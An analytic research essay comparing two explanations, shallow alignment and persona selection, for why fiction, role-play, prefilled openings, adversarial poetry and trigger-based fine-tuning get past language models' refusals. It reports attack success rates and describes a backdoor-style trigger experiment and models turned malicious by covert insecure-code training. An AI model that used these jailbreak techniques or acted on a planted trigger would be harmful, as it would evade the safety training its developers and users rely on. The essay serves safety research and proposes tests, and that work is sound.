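Lyu and colleagues found that models often don't return to a refusal after text from a harmful answer interrupts it, although a refusal should be hard to leave if models tend to continue the branch they are on. Llama-2-7B-Chat and an aligned version of Gemma 2 failed to return in more than three quarters of tests. After further training on ordinary refusals, the Llama model failed to return in 77% to 86% of tests, depending on how much harmful text there was. The figures were almost the same, 75% to 84%, when the harmful text came at the start of the response. The researchers counted any continuation with no refusal phrase in the next 50 tokens, so some of these continuations may have been harmless.

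This is consistent with the finding that safety training mostly changes the opening, because we would expect a model that behaves like its base model after the first few tokens to follow whatever text came last. But this also shows that a safe opening doesn't protect the rest of the response. Lyu and colleagues conclude that safety training should teach models to leave a harmful branch wherever it starts, and that depth, measured in tokens, isn't the basic quantity.

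In the models discussed so far, the first tokens written are also the first tokens of the response. Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, in any order, so the first tokens written can be anywhere in the response. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used two such models to test whether the order of writing matters apart from position. Before the model began to write, they placed an agreeable phrase at different points in the blank response to a harmful request.

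| Where the agreeable phrase stood | Harmful answers, LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Harmful answers, Dream-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| At the start | 93.9% | 74.1% |
| A quarter of the way in | 51.1% | 20.5% |
| Halfway | 38.3% | 5.1% |
| Three quarters of the way in | 29.7% | 5.1% |

In LLaDA, a phrase three quarters of the way through the response raised the rate of harmful answers more than twentyfold, so what the model commits to early matters even when it isn't at the beginning of the text. But position clearly matters too, and in Dream a late phrase had little effect. A phrase at the start may have more room after it for harmful text. Diffusion models also see the text on both sides of a blank, so these results may not carry over to ordinary chat models. They do suggest that "the first few tokens" conflates what the model settles first with what the reader sees first.

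For fiction, the shallow account is more plausible if the opening matters because it selects a branch, meaning a kind of text that the model then continues. An opening about rain on a kitchen window commits the model to a scene, though not to anything harmful, and the response stays a story as it continues. If the user has asked for a scene in which a woman explains how she descales her kettle, the story is heading toward that explanation from the start. A refusal in the Assistant's voice would be an odd next sentence at both the fifth token and the five-hundredth.

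However, "branch" is vaguer than token position. Lyu's formal assumption concerns exact next tokens, and it fits fiction badly because a story can continue in many ways. The woman might explain about the vinegar, or the phone might ring. Lyu and colleagues also suggest comparing the probabilities the model assigns to a harmful continuation and to a refusal at any point in a response. Researchers could apply that measure to stories, but it would miss safe continuations like the phone call, which continue the story without a refusal.

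A lasting branch also includes whoever is speaking. When the woman starts to explain, the model is continuing the scene and also writing as her. According to the persona account, writing as her is what makes the difference. The more of the story is included in the branch under the shallow account, the harder it is to tell the two accounts apart.

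## How the shallow account explains compliance with fiction

Qi and colleagues used shallow alignment to explain why prefilling, adversarial suffixes, unusual sampling settings and fine-tuning can defeat a model's refusals. They didn't apply it to fiction or role play, and nobody seems to have published a full argument for doing so. The extension is easy to make, though, because they write that this kind of alignment "quickly falls apart if anything triggers a non-refusal prefix", and asking for a story looks like a simple way to trigger one.

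In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Safety training changes a model's probabilities mainly over the opening of a response.
2. A request for a story makes a narrative opening likely and a refusal prefix unlikely.
3. After an opening that isn't a refusal, the aligned model continues much as its base model would.
4. The model therefore complies, and it doesn't need to take on a new character to do so.

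The conclusion relies on an unstated assumption that the base model would write the harmful content when a story called for it. If the argument works, we don't need a change of character to explain compliance, but such a change might still happen and add to the effect. Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, is similarly cautious about defences in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, calling deep alignment necessary but not sufficient for making them more robust.

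### Can a prompt act through the opening?

The evidence that safety training mainly affects the opening of an answer comes from plain requests, often with prefilled answers, whereas a story changes the prompt. One of Qi's fine-tuning experiments is closer to this case because it added a trigger to some prompts. The researchers trained models on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals, and on 100 harmful requests that contained the trigger and were paired with harmful answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat then gave harmful answers to 7.6% of test requests without the trigger and 90.9% with it. With a training method that protects the first five tokens of the answer, the rate with the trigger was 10.9%. For Gemma, the same method lowered that rate from 82.3% to 1.9%.

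A trigger in the prompt can switch off a model's refusals, and most of that effect can depend on the opening of the response. This supports extending the shallow account to fiction, but a trigger means only what the model learns about it in training, whereas a story has plenty of meaning that could directly affect every later token.

An early decision can also control a response without being the only thing that safety training changes. The models in *ShallowDefend* (2026) write an explicit decision line before they reply. By overwriting this line, the researchers found that the decision controlled the reply. They also found that training had strengthened the reply itself. The researchers had designed the models to work this way, so we can't infer from this result how ordinary safety training works.

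### Does asking for a story prevent a refusal?

Refusals start in only a few ways, unlike other responses. In *SDialog* (2025), the most likely first token for harmless requests was "Here", with an average probability of only 0.26, while refused requests shared a small set of first tokens. When a prompt steers the model away from those few refusal tokens, the response can start in many other ways.

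In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) rely on this difference when they study how to restore a refusal after a successful jailbreak. They count the refusal as restored if the response's first token matches the one that began the model's refusal of the original request. They report that this shortcut works well in practice, though it sometimes fails. Their jailbreaks came from 35 methods, not all of which used fiction. A response that complies is also unlikely to begin like a refusal, whatever made it comply.

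The main objection to the shallow account is that a response's opening words could be a symptom of whatever makes the model comply, rather than the cause. Suppose the model complies because it is writing as a smuggler. Its first words will then be a smuggler's words, so an observer will see a non-refusal opening followed by compliance, just as the shallow account predicts.

Chowdhury and colleagues found that in successful role-play jailbreaks, the model's internal states still distinguished harmful from harmless requests while it read the request, but the difference weakened at the assistant header, before the model had written anything. A defender of the shallow account can reasonably reply that the model computes the probabilities of its first token from its internal states at the end of the header, so a lower chance of refusal should be visible there. The finding is compatible with both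 accounts. Only experiments that change the opening of the response while keeping everything else the same can separate the opening's effect from the effect of whatever caused it.

Refusals might also become less likely for a reason unrelated to narrative. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, had one model answer harmful questions and another write new questions that would produce those answers. The new questions had no story or role, and the researchers didn't ask for jailbreaks. The attack success rate was still 82% on GPT-4 and 93% on GPT-3.5. Those models are old, and each original question had many chances to succeed because it led to many new ones.

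Addepalli and colleagues suggest that safety training depends too much on the surface features of a request. This would explain why a model doesn't begin with a refusal, and shallow alignment could then explain why it goes on to comply. The two explanations fit together well, but if both are right, a plain paraphrase might be as effective as a story at getting the model to comply.

### Does the model then continue as its base model would?

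In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) tested whether a prefilled agreement works by disabling something specific to safety training. Language models draw on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, and Kwon blocked the early part of the response from attending to the prefilled words. In a small base model from the Qwen family, the share of responses with harmful content fell from 64% to 25%. Blocking a similar amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. A larger base model with 7 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Since nobody had trained these models to refuse, the prefilled words must have worked mainly through the ordinary tendency to continue a text.

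That supports the third step of the argument for prefilling. But Kwon also points out that prefilling doesn't change the prompt, so it can't change the model's internal reading of the request. A jailbreak that rewrites the prompt can change that reading. This is the best objection to extending Qi's idea to fiction, because the probability of every token in the response depends on the prompt as well as the tokens before it.

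Another of Kwon's results strengthens the objection. The aligned Qwen model complied with nearly everything after a full-strength prefill, but after a weaker one it refused 41 of 70 requests and complied with 29. The strength of its internal harm signal predicted which requests it would refuse only moderately well, scoring between 0.63 and 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, this suggests that an aligned model can keep using what it read in the prompt after starting its response with something other than a refusal, provided that the opening doesn't commit it too strongly to complying, which a first sentence about rain on a kitchen window would not do.

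A defender of the shallow account can reply that a base model's response also depends on the prompt. On this account, the aligned model continues as the base model would when given the same prompt and the same opening. A fictional framing can therefore change the rest of the response a great deal without contradicting the account, as long as it changes the base model's response in the same way.

### Compliance as a sum over openings

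We can state the disagreement more exactly by sorting openings into classes that don't overlap and cover every case. Let f be the request in a particular frame, such as a plain question or a story, and let o be a class of opening. Then

$$P(\text{harm} \mid f) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid f)\, P(\text{harm} \mid f, o)$$

The first factor is the chance of each opening given the frame, and the second is the chance of a harmful answer given the frame and that opening. The equation holds for any model. In its strict form, the shallow account adds the claim that fiction changes only the first factor.

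The numbers in this example are invented. In it, a response either opens with a refusal or doesn't, and one that opens with a refusal is never harmful.

| | Plain request | Fiction, strict prediction | Fiction, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that open with a refusal | 98% | 10% | 10% |
| Responses that open in another way | 2% | 90% | 90% |
| Harmful answers after another opening | 50% | 50% | 90% |
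| Harmful answers overall | 1% | 45% | 81% |

The plain request gets a harmful answer 1% of the time (0.02 × 0.50). If fiction only made refusals rarer, the rate would rise to 45% (0.90 × 0.50). It couldn't go above 50% even if refusals disappeared. The observed rate is 81%, so the chance of harm after a non-refusal opening must have risen from 50% to 90% (0.81 / 0.90). The strict shallow account explains 44 points of the 80-point increase and leaves 36 unexplained.

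Nearly all of the 36 points depend on both the change in the opening and the change in the second factor, because the two factors multiply. If fiction had raised the second factor to 90% but left the refusals in place, the overall rate would have been only 1.8%. A change of character could therefore have a large effect in stories and still hardly show where the model keeps opening with refusals.

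A defender of the shallow account can again compare the aligned model with its base model. Suppose researchers give the base model the same story request and the same openings, and its rate of harmful answers also rises from 50% to about 90%. Safety training would then make little difference after the opening, and a looser version of the shallow account could still be right. If the base model's rate stayed at 50%, the aligned model's additional harmful answers would have to come from something it learned after the base model was trained, perhaps a greater readiness to follow instructions or play a part.

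How we sort the openings matters too. A single token is often not enough to tell a refusal from an agreement. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026), an intervention sometimes recovered the first part of a refusal, "I'm", and the model then continued with "happy" instead of "sorry". Some responses may also be neither refusals nor simple agreements. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025), a model cast as a historian opened in the voice of an AI language model, warned that the material was inappropriate, and then supplied it.

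### Why the openings have to match

To test the strict account, researchers have to compare the second factor across frames. Counting how many of the responses that didn't open with a refusal were harmful in each frame wouldn't be a fair comparison, because the openings would differ. After a plain question about a kettle, the few non-refusals might begin "It depends on the kettle", while the stories might begin with rain or a ringing phone. Any difference in harm could come from those words rather than from the frame.

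If a model refuses 98% of plain requests, the 2% it accepts are probably the mildest, but it may also accept severe requests when they are framed as fiction. The accepted requests would then differ between the two framings, so researchers need to use the same requests in both and start the model's response with the same words each time.

It is hard to use the same opening for a fictional request and a plain question. If the answer to a plain question began with a sentence about rain, the model might treat the sentence as a mistake or recognise that somebody else wrote it. Researchers could use openings that suit both frames, such as "Half a cup of white vinegar", which could begin a set of instructions or a character's first line of dialogue. They could also try each frame's typical openings in both frames, which would show how much harm depends on the opening, on the frame, and on whether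 the two fit together.

Researchers also have to decide in advance how long an opening is. If it could be as long as the whole response, the second factor would always be 0 or 1, no frame could change it, and the shallow account would be true by definition. Kwon's experiments give some idea of a reasonable length for a small model. Kwon prefilled an agreement, then strengthened the model's internal harm signal over different parts of a window containing the prefilled words and the next 18 tokens. Strengthening it over the first half brought back refusals in 42% of cases, about the same as over the whole window. The figure was 9% for the first token alone and 6% for the second half, even at double strength. The opening that matters seems to be longer than one token but not much longer than a sentence.

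Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, came close to a matched comparison. They started the model's reply with a fixed opening, both for plain requests and for requests that an existing automated method had reworded and placed in scenarios. The attack success rate was 4% with plain requests and 74% with altered ones for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 57% and 92% for DeepSeek V3, and 91% and 96% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

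The prefilled opening was nearly enough by itself for GPT-3.5, but the prompt mattered far more for Claude. The altered requests succeeded 64% of the time without the opening, and adding it raised their success rate by only about 11 points. When the opening was already in place, altering the requests raised the rate by about 70 points. This is hard to reconcile with the strict account. A defender could say that a short, generic agreement still left Claude free to refuse in the next few words, and that a longer opening would have narrowed the gap. The method also changed both the wording and the scenario, so the 70 points can't all be attributed to fiction.

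### Poems, tables and literary analysis

If a non-refusal opening is enough to produce compliance, requests for other formats should work as well as requests for stories. For example, a response to a request for a table of kettles and how to descale each one will probably begin with a column heading. On the strict account, a table should get as much compliance as a story if both make refusals equally rare and their openings commit the model equally. *MMJailBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that accept images as well as text, would be a good starting point for testing this. It keeps the harmful intent fixed while varying the framing, and its six framings include stories, structured output and code. Researchers would also need to record how each response opened.

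There is more research on poems. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), 20 hand-written poems had an average attack success rate of 62% across 25 models. When the researchers automatically converted 1,200 harmful prompts into verse, the success rate was up to three times that of the prose versions. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026), Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues tested one model, Qwen3-14B, on a similar set of prompts. It gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prose prompts and 46.9% of the poems.

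These results show that a prompt can get past refusals without assigning the model a character. They are weaker evidence for the shallow account than they first appear, because the poem is the prompt, and the model can answer it in ordinary prose. It may therefore be irrelevant that verse doesn't open with a refusal.

Sorokoletova and colleagues looked for the cause by adding and removing poetic devices in 30 pairs of prompts. Removing the rhyme turned 5 of 30 harmful answers into refusals, and adding rhyme to the prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into harmful answers. But in all 7 cases, fitting the rhyme had meant dropping words that tend to trigger refusals, and the researchers attribute the change to the missing words. They conclude that many small irregularities of style together produce the harmful answers, rather than any single device. This fits the idea that safety training is tied to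 the surface wording of requests. Shallow alignment could still explain what happens after a model fails to refuse.

Literary analysis is a better test, since the user asks for a particular kind of response. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models short cyberpunk tales containing harmful material and asked for a structural analysis like those folklorists write. The attack success rate averaged 71.3%, ranging from about a third for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-Max. The shallow account explains this case well, because a structural analysis has its own standard way of beginning and nobody asked the models to speak as a character. But the tales already contained harmful material, and a model may be more willing to restate something than to supply it. A matched test would start the model's response with the same words after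 the tale and after a plain request for the same information.

### Reluctant heroes and late disclosures

Suppose a user asks for a scene in which a neighbour wants to know how a woman descales her kettle, but the woman never shares household secrets. Another user asks for the same scene with a talkative woman. Both scenes can open with the same description of rain on a window. If only the opening mattered, they should be equally likely to reveal the method, which is hard to believe.

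The shallow account doesn't have to predict this, because the base model would also tend to keep the woman in character. A reluctant hero should therefore reduce disclosure by about the same amount in the base and aligned models. If the reduction were much larger in the aligned model, safety training would be affecting the story well after its opening. A difference between reluctant and talkative heroes in the aligned model alone would be weak evidence of that, since any competent fiction writer would treat them differently.

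Stories in which the harmful part comes late may support the shallow account less than they seem to. The opening is long past by then, and Lyu and colleagues found that models also tend to continue harmful text that appears late in a response. But the researchers inserted that text, whereas a model writing a story has to get to the harmful part by itself and has many chances to avoid it. Story openings should therefore lead to harm less reliably than openings that agree to answer. If fiction gets more compliance than a matched opening of that kind, the strict account has even more to explain.

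The chance of a late disclosure is also the chance that the story reaches the point where the woman could explain, multiplied by the chance that she then does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both models reach this point in 80% of stories, and that the woman then explains 90% of the time in the base model's stories and 45% of the time in the aligned model's. The overall disclosure rates would be 72% and 36%, so safety training would have halved the harm by acting hundreds of tokens into the response. To detect this, researchers would have to stop both models just before the disclosure and compare what they write next.

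### Refusals spoken in character

A model playing a pirate might answer the kettle question with "Arr, that secret goes to the grave with me." This is a refusal from the start, though it doesn't use a stock refusal prefix. A story might instead begin "I cannot abide a furred kettle" and then answer the question in full. A program that looks for stock phrases would misclassify both responses, so a fair test of the shallow account has to classify openings by what they mean in context.

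Sorting by meaning is fairer but complicates the account. Qi and colleagues showed that a few fixed words could make a base model appear safe. If an aligned model reliably refuses in pirate dialect, it has learned something more general than those words. Its alignment could still be shallow if its probabilities differ from the base model's only in the first sentence of its reply.

A refusal that comes later in the story is harder for the shallow account to explain. Suppose the scene opens, the neighbour asks about the kettle, and the woman says she would rather not tell. The response is harmless even though it didn't open with a refusal. A few such scenes are consistent with the shallow account, because characters in ordinary fiction also keep secrets and a base model will sometimes write them that way. But if an aligned model's characters keep dangerous secrets far more often than its base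 model's characters do, then safety training has affected more than the opening, and characters other than the Assistant, which neither account predicts in its simplest form.

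## The persona account and where its predictions differ

The persona account explains compliance by which character the model is speaking as, rather than by how its response begins. Two 2026 publications, both by researchers connected with Anthropic, supply most of the theory and evidence. One sets out the general idea, and the other looks for the Assistant persona inside three open models. Neither is mainly about fiction, so applying them to fictional requests takes some further reasoning.

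### Characters learned in pretraining

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that to continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, a base model has to predict what each will do, which requires some representation of what they know and want. Pretraining text is full of real people, fictional characters and fictional machines, so a base model learns to portray many of these characters, which Marks and colleagues call personas. Post-training, which turns a base model into an aligned one, then refines one persona, the Assistant.

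The formal version of *the persona selection model* treats training examples as evidence. A base model has a probability distribution over what sort of character the Assistant might be, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Each example raises the probability of characters who would have given that response and lowers the probability of the others. After training on many refusals, most of the probability lies on characters who refuse, but the prompt can still shift it. Some jailbreak prompts contain a long series of exchanges in which the Assistant answers harmful questions. On this view, these prompts work because the exchanges are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant answers everything.

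A prompt could therefore replace the Assistant with another speaker or make the Assistant itself more compliant. The persona account of fiction relies mainly on the first. It fits role-play prompts better than plain fictional framing, because the Assistant can write a scene as its author rather than as a character. A defender would have to argue that the model stops writing as the Assistant when it reaches a character's lines, such as a smuggler's, or that it writes the whole story as a novelist with fewer scruples than the Assistant.

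Much of the evidence for the persona account comes from fine-tuning. When researchers trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, the models also began to express a desire to harm people. Marks and colleagues argue that someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious, so the training made the Assistant more like a malicious person. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the models didn't become malicious in other ways. These results suggest training can change many traits at once by changing the character. But unlike fine-tuning, a story changes only the prompt and leaves the model's weights as they were.

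### Locating the Assistant among 275 roles

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant in models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and consultant. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under each of five system messages, giving 1,200 responses. The researchers discarded responses that didn't take on the role, then averaged the activations over all the tokens in the remaining responses. They also collected responses from each model speaking as itself.

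They then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant. The default Assistant was only 3% of the full range from the consultants' end. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 27% of the range from either end.

This led Lu and colleagues to define the Assistant Axis as a difference between averages:

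$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar{a}_r$$

Here ā<sub>Assistant</sub> is the average activation when the model speaks as itself, and ā<sub>r</sub> is the average when it fully plays role r, one of R roles. Researchers measure how Assistant-like the model is at a given moment by projecting its current activation h onto v, which gives the number ⟨h, v⟩. A higher number means the model is more like the Assistant.

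Much of this structure exists before safety training. When the researchers ran the base version of Gemma on the same responses, its main direction was almost the same as the aligned version's. Pushing the activations of two base models toward the Assistant end made them more likely to say they had supportive or professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant. This fits the claim that post-training builds the Assistant out of characters already present in the base model.

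However, the averages cover whole responses, so the axis may partly measure style, such as the vocabulary a model uses when it plays a ghost. Further experiments would also be needed to determine whether a change of character causes a response's opening or results from it.

### Prompts that assign a harmful character

Lu and colleagues tested the three models on 1,100 pairs of a question and a persona likely to go along with some kind of harm. The models gave harmful responses to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these pairs, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given only the question.

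That gap overstates how often a persona overcame a refusal. Some of the questions, such as how to cut a company's overheads, are innocent without the persona, so a model that answers them with ordinary business advice hasn't refused. The answer becomes harmful only when the model answers as a tax evader.

When the researchers pushed activations toward the Assistant end, the rate of harmful responses fell substantially. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the model engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. So a response can become safe without opening with a refusal, which the shallow account doesn't lead us to expect. But the push acted on every token, including the first, so it may have changed the opening in another way that led to a harmless answer.

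Another experiment measured the model's position on the axis before it received a harmful question. The model played one of the 275 roles and answered an unrelated question in the first turn, then received one of 440 harmful questions in the next. The further its first response was from the Assistant end, the more often its second was harmful (correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). Position on the axis therefore accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Some of the rest depends on which character the model plays. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

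Lu and colleagues also studied longer conversations with simulated users. Requests for creative writing in a particular voice tended to move models away from the Assistant end, while practical how-to questions kept them near it. This suggests asking for fiction could shift the model's persona even when the prompt doesn't assign a role. The effect seems modest, though, since Qwen and Llama mostly stayed within the Assistant's range in conversations about writing. The researchers also didn't test whether this drift made the models comply with harmful requests.

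### Limiting drift from the Assistant

If moving away from the Assistant makes models comply, preventing that movement should reduce compliance. Lu and colleagues tried this with a method called activation capping, which sets a minimum value τ for the projection:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 10. If the projection is 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 4, the minimum is −6, so the rule adds 6v and raises the projection to 10. Lu and colleagues set τ close to the Assistant's average and applied the rule at every token, in several layers at once.

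With the best settings, capping cut harmful responses to persona prompts by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama. It caused no overall loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is good evidence that something the axis measures helps to cause harmful role play. But the researchers chose the settings because they did well on the same kinds of test, so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts. Even a 60% cut from the rates above would leave about 26% to 35% of responses harmful.

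Other studies give reason to doubt that the axis fully captures which character is speaking. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined how models drift during long coding sessions. Pushing Qwen 3 32B toward the Assistant end restored its position on the axis but not the behaviour that had changed. In *Social Priors* (2026), four altered versions of a model had all moved away from the Assistant end, but capping had no effect on the behaviour the researchers measured. A model can evidently be back in the Assistant's range without acting like the Assistant, though neither result concerns harmful requests framed as fiction.

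Capping as currently applied also doesn't separate the two accounts, because it can change the opening of the response. Researchers could start every response with the same words and cap only after them. If capping still made responses less harmful, the opening couldn't be the whole explanation.

### A strong form and a weak form

The persona account has two forms, which make different predictions. In the strong form, safety belongs only to the Assistant character, so an aligned model writes any other character just as its base model would. In the weak form, safety training affects the model more broadly, and the character it is writing changes how readily it refuses. A smuggler written by an aligned model would then be less careful than the Assistant but more careful than a smuggler written by the base model.

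Marks and colleagues don't hold the strong form. They report that aligned models usually continue text much as base models do when there is no chat formatting, as the strong form predicts, but they also describe exceptions. In one test, the Assistant's preferences affected text written in the user's voice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model likes and a seriously harmful one. It continued with the result that selected the harmless task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of this test, the base model typically gave the two results about equal probability.

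They also gave the model a document, again without chat formatting, that had begun to list the steps for making a biological weapon. The model changed the subject every time. This is a problem for the strong form of the persona account, because the Assistant wasn't speaking, and for the strict shallow account, because the text had already begun with harmful content instead of a refusal. The result may be a special case, since developers train models especially hard against helping with such weapons.

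Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, or that training may add something like a content filter that applies whichever character is speaking. They also cite evidence that a small share of a model's internal features (patterns of activation) appear only after post-training, and that some of these relate to refusal. Training may therefore partly create refusal, rather than draw it from a character the model already knew.

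Lu and colleagues' results are compatible with either form. They conclude that leaving the Assistant persona makes harmful traits possible, but they don't conclude that it removes the effects of safety training. The harmless angel persona in their results doesn't show which form is correct, because a base model would presumably write a harmless angel too.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) offers some support for the weak form. It identifies features that produce the Assistant's typical traits and checks whether they remain active when a model plays four other characters. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for every character. An early feature that introduces the model's identity as an AI was active in 47% to 98.9% of samples, depending on the character. The Assistant therefore seems to persist when the model plays a role, though these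 features concern manner and identity rather than refusal.

### What each account predicts

The table compares the persona account with the strict shallow account, in which fictional framing changes only how likely each opening of the response is. Several predictions use the base model as a baseline.

| Test | Shallow account | Persona account | Do the predictions differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled compliant opening, no fiction | High compliance | High compliance, because the opening suggests a careless speaker | No |
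| Prefilled neutral opening, no fiction | As much compliance as the base model gives after the same words | Little compliance, because the Assistant is still speaking | Yes |
| Fiction with a conscientious character | As much compliance as the base model gives in the same story | Strong form: the same as the base model. Weak form: less than the base model | Only on the weak form |
| A format that doesn't open with a refusal, with no character | As much compliance as a story whose opening commits the model equally | Little compliance | Yes |
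| The same opening under different frames | The aligned model matches its base model under every frame | The aligned model is much safer than its base model when the Assistant speaks, and less so or not at all when someone else does | Yes |
| Recovery training on plain requests only | The protection carries over to fiction | Strong form: fiction still works. Weak form: partial protection | Yes, especially on the strong form |
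| A return to the Assistant's voice mid-story | No return of refusals, if no new turn begins | Refusals become likely again | Yes, if no new turn begins |

The row on conscientious characters is weak evidence for the persona account. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) found that, of the personas it assigned to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one low in conscientiousness was the most dangerous, but a base model would also write a careless person as careless. The study's control makes the result harder to interpret. When the researchers replaced the persona material with neutral dialogue, the overall attack success rate fell to 2.8%, but the tests that corresponded to the low-conscientiousness persona still had the highest rate, 9.1%. The researchers suggest that even neutral dialogue carries traces of personality, but those tests may instead have differed in some way unrelated to character.

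Some evidence already exists on prompts with no assigned character. Most of the effect of the role-play wrappers that Chowdhury and colleagues tested came from the scenario and closing instructions. Adding the persona alone to a plain request raised harmful compliance by only 3.7 points. A defender of the persona account can reply that a scenario set in military intelligence implies a certain kind of speaker without naming one. A request for a table or a piece of code would be a better test, because it implies hardly anything about who is answering.

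Recovery training teaches a model to return to refusing after it has begun a harmful response. If developers trained a model this way using only plain requests, and fictional requests still got harmful responses, the strong persona account could explain this as a case where only the Assistant had learned to recover. But models also often fail to apply new training to unfamiliar prompts, which could explain the same result. Researchers could check by testing the same model on an equally unfamiliar format that has no character. If the model recovered in that format but not in fiction, the persona account would be the better explanation.

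Lu and colleagues describe a conversation that bears on the last row. They told Qwen to play an information broker involved in insider trading, and it answered a series of unethical questions. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, and the model's activations gradually returned to the Assistant's range. When the user next asked a harmful question, the model refused in half of repeated runs. The persona account explains this easily, but shallow alignment could explain it too. Each answer began a new turn, and the harmless exchanges may have made a refusal prefix more likely. A cleaner test would be whether the Assistant's voice returns within a single response, for example in a note about the method after the kettle scene ends.

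### Why prefilling can't decide

The persona account offers another explanation for Qi and colleagues' prefilling results, which seem at first to favour the shallow account because nobody asked the model to play a character. On the persona account, a harmful opening is itself evidence about who is speaking. Marks and colleagues make this argument about adversarial suffixes, which make an agreeable opening more likely. They argue that once the response has begun that way, the model predicts that the Assistant is complying and continues accordingly.

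Bayes' rule shows how strong this evidence could be. Let c be a possible speaker, x the prompt and y<sub>≤k</sub> the first k tokens of the response. Then

$$P(c \mid x, y_{\le k}) \propto P(c \mid x)\, P(y_{\le k} \mid x, c)$$

Suppose that, after a plain question about descaling a kettle, the model gives a 99% probability that the response comes from a careful speaker and a 1% probability that it comes from a careless one. The careful speaker would begin with "Half a cup of white vinegar" once in 1,000 responses, and the careless one would do so half the time. If someone prefills those words, the probability that the speaker is careless rises from 1% to about 83% (0.005 / (0.005 + 0.00099)).

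The persona account would explain the main features of Qi's results. A few harmful tokens have a large effect because they establish who is speaking, and further tokens add little because the speaker's character is already nearly settled. The aligned and base models make similar predictions later in a harmful answer because both are by then writing as someone who gives harmful answers. The persona account didn't predict these findings in advance, but it fits them about as well as the shallow alignment account does.

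Measuring the model's position on the Assistant Axis after a harmful prefill wouldn't settle the question either. The activations might move because the speaker had changed, or because harmful text produces different activations whoever is speaking.

A neutral opening is different because both speakers might use it. Suppose the careful speaker would begin with "Kettles come in many sizes" in 2% of responses and the careless one in 4%. Prefilling those words then raises the probability that the speaker is careless from 1% to only about 2%. The persona account therefore predicts that the model will soon refuse or change the subject, while the strict shallow account predicts that the aligned model will answer as often as its base model does.

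If the persona account is right, a model that recognises a prefill as someone else's text should resist it more, because it has less reason to infer a careless speaker from it. Experiments on prefill awareness count slightly against this account, because models' recognition of inserted text was largely separate from their resistance to it, at least on harmless questions.

### Whether the persona account can fail

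The reply about prefilling makes the persona account harder to test. If every opening that leads to compliance counts as evidence of a careless speaker, no experiment with openings could count against the account. A reader raised a similar objection in the comments on *the persona selection model*, arguing that the account could have explained the opposite insecure-code results equally well. Most people who write insecure code are unskilled, not malicious, so a model that stayed harmless would have seemed to fit too. A co-author replied that the training examples looked malicious rather than careless. He also pointed to models that learned to use outdated bird names and then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. The opposite result would be hard to explain in that case.

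A successful new prediction supports an account more than an explanation after the fact does, and at least one later study comes closer to testing such a prediction. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories in which characters responded to a trigger in opposing ways. The Assistant picked up the behaviour of the character who was more like an assistant. When the system message gave models a different persona, the general finding held for that persona too. The prediction could easily have failed, for example if the Assistant had copied both characters equally.

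To make the persona account equally testable for fiction, researchers must decide who is speaking before seeing whether the model complies. They could ask independent judges how willing each character would be to share dangerous information, then check whether those ratings predict compliance beyond what the base model does. They could also check whether a harmful prefill makes the rest of the response careless in ways unrelated to the request, perhaps with more false claims about harmless subjects, as it should if the prefill brings in a careless speaker. If only the harmful answer changes, the idea of a new speaker adds little to the shallow account.

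The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cites persona research as a reason for training Reflection's model Beam to keep its identity as an AI assistant, including when users try to alter it. Beam also had separate safety training, so its behaviour alone can't show what the identity training contributed. A developer could isolate that effect by giving the identity training to one of two otherwise identical models and comparing their responses to harmful role-play prompts. The persona account predicts that the model with identity training will comply less often, even though it has seen no extra refusals of harmful requests.

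Three of the tests in the table separate the accounts most clearly: the neutral opening, the format with no character, and the same opening under different frames. The neutral opening and the different frames are most useful when combined. The invented figures below compare harmful answers after the same neutral opening in reply to a plain request and in a smuggler's story.

| | Plain request | Smuggler's story |
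|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 70% |
| Aligned model, shallow account | 40% | 70% |
| Aligned model, strong persona account | 5% | 70% |
| Aligned model, weak persona account | 5% | 45% |

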